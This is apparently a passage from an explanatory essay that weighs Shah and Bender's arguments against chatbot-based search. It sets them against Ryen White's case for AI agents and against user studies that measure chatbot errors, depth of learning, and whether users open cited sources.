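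A more accurate system could mislead people more often if they checked fewer of its answers. Suppose the weaker system makes 50 errors in 100 answers and the better one makes five. If people checked 96% of the weaker system's answers and only 20% of the better system's, two errors would get through from the weaker system and four from the better one. But if they checked half of the weaker system's answers, 25 errors would get through, compared with at most five from the better system even if they checked none of its answers. If the better system made only one error in 100, it would mislead people more often only if the share of its answers left unchecked were over 50 times the weaker system's. The claim therefore becomes harder to sustain as models improve.

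Dropping the assumptions helps Bender in some ways. A good system's rare errors may be so subtle that even readers who check the answer miss them, as they might with the abortion statistic. People may also ask a trusted system many more questions, including questions about their medication that they would never ask a system that was wrong half the time. If they asked the weaker system 100 questions and a 95% accurate system 1,000, each would give 50 wrong answers. Counting only errors, however, leaves out the better system's 950 correct answers.

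### Bad search engines, fallible people and happy users

Bender agrees that traditional search engines are bad, but replies that a change isn't an improvement just because the present system is poor. She is right, but someone choosing between two existing tools needs to know which is worse. On one measure, the two are similar. Zhang and colleagues found that security services flagged as malicious 0.23% to 0.34% of the domains each AI engine cited, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing.

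Bender answers the objection that people can be wrong too by saying that people are accountable for what they say and that others know them as individuals with particular expertise. She also finds the comparison dehumanizing. Chatbots do differ from doctors in accountability, but they differ less from an anonymous forum post in a list of results. Bender has since written that responsibility is "no less present" when a task is automated, but is harder to trace because many people contribute to a system and software licenses deny liability. Regulators can assign some of that responsibility. In August 2026 the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Kerche and colleagues explain that this obliges OpenAI to assess and reduce risks from the way ChatGPT selects sources. Bender's reply still doesn't address how often chatbots and people are wrong, which matters a good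 deal to someone deciding whom to ask.

Bender's answer to satisfied users is the weakest of these three. She says she is sorry to hear it and hopes they will reconsider, in light of her other arguments or of the systems' environmental and social effects. She could have argued that satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, since Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that the number and type of citations strongly influence users even when the citations are wrong. But user satisfaction does count against a different claim. In 2022 Shah and Bender called the expert-like answering system "a technologist's dream" and saw no evidence that anyone had been asking for it. Many people now choose to open a chatbot, which is evidence of demand, though seeing an AI Overview by default is not.

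### How others received the argument

Google's only response in the press coverage of 2022 came from Jane Park, a communications manager for Google Search. She told MIT Technology Review that the company agreed there were open challenges in language understanding, was taking "a very cautious approach" and had no plans yet to turn the new research into products. Her response addressed the technical objection but not the conceptual one. By late 2023 Google was testing generated answers in Search and promoting them as "taking more of the work out of searching".

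In the same article Stein explained why objections like Shah and Bender's might have little commercial effect. People who never look at the second page of results won't want to read competing arguments either, he said, and anything less convenient will appeal to fewer users. Bender wasn't opposed to every spoken answer, and used a Google Assistant in her kitchen to convert units in recipes.

The researchers Memon and West took up Shah and Bender's question of whether speed should be the main goal of search. They described a trade-off between efficiency and reliability, and called the loss of provenance the fundamental problem with generated answers. Both work with Shah at the University of Washington's Information School, so this agreement comes from close colleagues. They also thought that a system that combines sources would inevitably lose diversity. Later measurements only partly support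 this.

Mitra, a researcher at Microsoft, makes a more political criticism in *Search and Society* (2024), arguing that the field has focused, with good reason, on fair rankings and false statements but has largely ignored how generative systems concentrate power and control. On this view, removing every error would not address the more important question of who decides what kind of search system gets built, and for what purpose. This argument is close to Shah and Bender's call for search as a public good.

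### The case for AI in complex searches

Ryen White, also of Microsoft, makes the strongest opposing case in *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents*, an article based on a talk he gave in 2023. White doesn't cite "Situating Search", but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about which searches suit a chatbot. Shah and Bender thought chat might serve simple lookups but would fail at exploration. White thinks ordinary search engines are good enough when people know exactly what they want, and AI assistants help most with complex, multi-step tasks.

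White starts by picturing a task as a tree, an idea he takes from a 2023 paper whose first author is Shah. The goal, such as a vacation in Paris, is at the top. Its parts are below it, and single actions such as queries and clicks are at the bottom. A traditional search engine has access only to the actions, so the searcher has to divide the goal into queries, read the results and put the findings together. White cites an estimate that half of all web searches go unanswered. In a conversation, people can state the goal itself, and the assistant can divide it up, run the searches and combine what it finds.

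The argument has force because it starts from the same observation as Shah and Bender's, that much searching is more than lookup. They want the system to support people's exploration, while he wants it to take over much of the exploring. His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. His examples of tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines are, by his own account, anecdotal, and Microsoft sells an assistant of this kind.

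White calls assistants "a complement to, not a replacement for" search engines and concedes much of what worries Shah and Bender. He lists verifying information among the tasks that are harder for machines than for people. Searchers hand over full control of how the answer is written, and they may learn less because they engage less with what they find. He proposes that assistants detect when someone is searching to learn, then give detailed explanations, link to teaching material, and help the person work closely with the sources.

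## What did the 2024 paper add, and what have studies of users found?

Shah and Bender, on the opposite side from White, had reached a similar idea in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), published in *ACM Transactions on the Web*. They argue that a search tool should sometimes require a little effort from its user. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all released chatbots by then, so the paper discusses existing products rather than the plans "Situating Search" addressed. Like the earlier paper, it argues from existing research and reports no experiment.

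### Ranking and generating

Shah and Bender first review what people want from a search tool and identify six qualities: relevance, novelty, speed, personalization, interactivity and transparency. They then compare systems that rank or classify existing documents, such as ordinary search engines, with systems that generate new text.

Ranking systems and generating systems can both give relevant results, but neither is better at everything. A ranking system can show a person something new only if somebody has published it, while a generating system can produce something that is both new and false. Ranking lets people examine the documents themselves, including where a page is hosted and what it links to. A chatbot offers conversation but removes that direct contact with the sources.

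Chatbots do better on personalization, because they can answer in simple language for a child or for someone still learning English. But Shah and Bender point out that the readers who most need the simpler version also find it hardest to check against the original, so they may not catch the chatbot's mistakes.

The paper also distinguishes three uses of language models in search, which makes its objection more precise:

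- Embeddings are the lists of numbers that let a system match documents by meaning. Shah and Bender see no loss to the user.
- Query expansion rewrites a person's query in several ways to match more documents. This makes the system a little harder to understand, but the person still reads the documents in their original setting.
- Answer writing puts generated text between the person and the documents. Shah and Bender see a high risk of false or misleading text here, whether the model works from retrieved pages or from its training alone.

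They write that linking the sources reduces that risk somewhat, but that user studies are needed to find out when and how often people click through to check.

### The case for friction

Shah and Bender use "friction" to mean a small amount of effort that a system requires of its user. They accept that people generally want searching to be easy, but claim that some effort gives people a chance to understand and question how a system reached its results, and to refine their query or even drop it. A system that goes straight to "the" answer removes that chance.

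Some of the research Shah and Bender review counts against their argument. In a survey of more than 1,300 crowd workers about search speed, 61% couldn't imagine a search engine that gave up speed for quality. People may benefit from effort they would rather avoid, but a 2016 study by Timothy Bickmore and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the case against chatbots. Its 89 participants had mixed levels of health literacy, and one task was to find a clinical trial that met certain criteria. Among those with low health literacy, 33% succeeded with the help of a conversational agent, and none with the search engine alone.

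The agent was not an LLM, and the percentages come from only part of a small sample. Shah and Bender cite the trial as evidence for interactivity, but it also shows a drawback of friction. The effort of ordinary searching was a barrier for these participants, and they learned nothing useful from failing. A defense of friction has to distinguish effort that helps people learn from effort that only keeps them from finding information. Shah and Bender don't offer a way to do this, and they list the right amount of friction among the questions for future research.

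### Four conditions for a beneficial use

Shah and Bender argue that using generated text to find information is beneficial and safe only if four conditions hold:

- The form of the language matters and the content doesn't.
- The text's fluency and apparent coherence would not mislead anyone.
- Someone can identify and filter out harmful biases and hateful content.
- The model's makers did not rely on data theft, exploitative labor or wasteful use of energy and water.

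Shah and Bender find two promising uses. One is asking how to express something in a programming language. They regard this as a kind of translation, and the programmer can largely check the answer by running the code. The other is finding a forgotten name, such as a film title, from a description, which the user can quickly confirm with an ordinary search. They still ask whether this second use justifies the environmental and social harm of building the model.

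The first condition is too strict. People search for content, and a film title is content too, so the condition excludes almost all searches. In both candidate uses, an answer is much easier to check than to find. That would be a better condition, and it would admit many more uses, including a factual question answered with a link to a page that settles it. The fourth condition is different in kind, because it could rule out a chatbot whose answers were always right. Shah and Bender cite reports that AI companies outsourced the labeling of disturbing text to poorly paid workers in countries such as Kenya. Those reports bear on whether companies should build such models this way, not on whether a searcher is better off with a list of links.

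An easy check also helps only if people do it. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers within days of the chatbot's release in November 2022. The site explained that the answers were often wrong but looked good, and that many people posted them without the expertise or willingness to check them.

### The web as an ecosystem

The 2024 paper adds an argument about people who may never use a chatbot. Shah and Bender compare the web to an ecosystem that depends on trust. Readers look for sources they can rely on, publishers try to show that they are reliable, and a tool that obscures where information comes from makes both harder.

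In October 2021 a Twitter user posted Google's summary of what to do when someone has a seizure. Google had taken a list from a University of Utah web page and run it together as a paragraph, but had left out the introductory words "Do not:". The summary therefore presented things to avoid as things to do, and a person reading it in an emergency would have had little time to notice. The source was reliable, but that did not protect readers once Google's software had removed the context.

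The other example is from Bender's own experience. In August 2023 she saw a charming picture of a baby peacock on Facebook, in a group called NATIONAL GEOGRAPHIC that had no connection to the magazine, and shared it. Two friends soon told her it was fake. When she searched Google the next day to see what the chicks really look like, the same synthetic image and others like it were prominent in the image results.

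The peacock example shows that synthetic material can reach people who search in the traditional way, so a ranked list protects them less. But it is a single case, and it involved people publishing generated images. A chatbot's answer to one person stays off the web unless somebody posts it. The ecosystem argument is therefore stronger against easy, unlabeled publishing than against chat as a way to search. People can also do this kind of damage without AI. Shah and Bender note that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote or edited almost half of the Scots Wikipedia.

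### Do people notice a wrong answer?

Spatharioti and three colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this in spring 2023. For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), they asked 90 Americans to choose vehicles for a delivery business. Each of five tasks offered two SUVs, and the right choice was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. The researchers randomly gave each person either a search engine built on Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5, which could not search the web and showed no links.

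People using GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.6 minutes per task, and people using the search engine took 3.4. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four tasks, at 95% and 92%. The last task included a Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers had picked because the model tended to give its cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy on that task was 47% with GPT-3.5 and 93% with the search engine.

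Of the 51 people using GPT-3.5, 27 received a wrong answer on that task. All 27 chose the wrong vehicle, and none asked a follow-up question to check the answer. At the end, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable. This supports Bender's fear that people stop checking a system that is usually right, although the tool gave them no sources to check.

The harm from this depends on how often the model errs. At these rates, the GPT-3.5 group would have been less accurate overall if more than about 6% of the tasks had been like the last one. But that threshold depends on the group's three-point lead on the easy tasks, which could be due to chance.

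In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether highlighting uncertain figures would reduce errors. All 120 participants used a tool built on GPT-3, again without web search, but some saw red highlights on figures that the model had given a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult task, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red highlights, and 58% when the tool also marked the more probable figures in green. Most people who saw highlights took longer because they asked at least one more question.

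This friction is useful because users have to make an effort mainly where something may be wrong. But the warnings were unusually dependable in this experiment. The researchers had given GPT-3 the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult task, so low probability and error tended to coincide. If a chatbot assigned high probability to a wrong answer, users would see no warning.

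### Do people learn less from a composed answer?

The largest body of evidence for Shah and Bender's conceptual objection comes from seven experiments with 10,462 participants in Melumad and Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Melumad and Yun propose that people who learn from a summary gain shallower knowledge because they don't have to find and combine the sources themselves.

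Hedrih (2026) describes several of the experiments in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to research how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imagined friend. In the second, 1,979 people each typed a single query and received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third, on how to lead a healthier life, compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview.

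People who used the summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. The advice they wrote was shorter and varied less from person to person. In a further experiment, 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from rated advice based on summaries as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to the library news site infoDOCKET (2025).

The second experiment is the most relevant to Shah and Bender's claim that a composed answer does harm even when it is right, because Melumad and Yun kept the facts the same and changed only their presentation. The results support the claim, but Melumad and Yun didn't test what participants knew. They inferred depth of learning from what participants reported and from the advice they wrote. Someone who learned just as much but felt less involved might also write shorter advice. Participants were paid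 regardless of the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to look for more information.

Other experiments found no such loss. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and rated the statements again. None of the chatbots searched the web, as newer ones do.

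Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount. The estimated difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval extends beyond the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so the trial found no difference but doesn't rule out a small one in either direction. The chatbot users also needed 6–10% less time. But judging factual statements is close to lookup, the kind of search where Shah and Bender expected a chatbot to do best.

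Taylor and Richey reported a similar result in *AI chatbots and political learning*, based on two nationally representative US survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned about as much as people who used Google, and better understood what they had researched.

In a more demanding test, *Search or Chat?* (August 2026), Yu and Karatoprak Ersen randomly assigned 194 people to use either a search engine or a chatbot to research a debated topic, such as whether to ban bottled water. The chatbot was built on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, apparently without web search. Before and after the research, participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own position. The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that chatbot users would do worse on both measures.

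Chatbot users and search users had similar results. Chatbot users listed an average of 2.77 new arguments and scored 2.82 out of 4 for critical reasoning, while search users listed 2.58 and scored 2.85. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Judging by the standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.4 fewer arguments with the chatbot to 0.8 more. The topics were also old, and many people already know the main arguments, which leaves less to learn from either tool.

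The chatbot users in this study spent longer than the search users, an average of 479 seconds compared with 329, whereas chatbot users in Melumad and Yun's experiments spent less time. One explanation for the conflicting results is that learning depends on effort, and that a chatbot reduces learning only when it leads people to stop early. That would support Shah and Bender's belief that effort matters, but not their preference for a list of results. It can't be the whole explanation, since Luettgau and colleagues' chatbot users learned about as much in less time.

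*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, a small study by Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), had 20 university students learn how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. The versions they used kept chat and search separate. Students visited more than five websites on average with Google and none with ChatGPT. Their ChatGPT queries were about twice as long, and some students asked for simpler explanations or told it how to shape the answer. Two science teachers who didn't know which tool a student had used gave the essays similar scores overall. The ChatGPT essays scored somewhat higher for accuracy (4.08 out of 5 compared with 3.6), but with 20 students and seven scores to compare, that difference could easily be chance.

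### Do people open the links?

Melumad and Yun also tested a version of ChatGPT that gave links to its sources. Only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants clicked on any of them, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, and the advice was still shallower than the advice from web search. This directly but only partly answers the question that Shah and Bender had left to user studies. Most participants did not use the links to compare sources. However, they had no personal stake in the answer, and someone deciding about a medicine might click more.

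Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that following the links or checking the facts would give users some of the benefits of a web search. He thought the study showed that people don't naturally use the tool as well as they could, and that they don't need to abandon it.

Page design can make a difference. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, randomly assigned 372 people to one of four layouts for the same chatbot, Perplexity's sonar-pro, which searched the web and cited what it found. One layout hid the list of sources behind a button, one showed each source when the user pointed at its citation, one put all the sources at the end of the answer, and one lined them up in a sidebar next to the sentences that cited them. Participants used the chatbot to write a short essay on universal health care, social media regulation or human gene editing.

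As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar scored higher than the others for critical thinking and for combining sources. Pointing at a citation to see its source made it easier to check a claim without interrupting the work. So a chatbot can keep sources in view, and some ways of doing this work better than others. But He and Liu required every participant to cite at least four sources, and did not include a search engine for comparison. Their experiment shows how layout helps people who have to use sources, but it did not measure how many would open one by choice.
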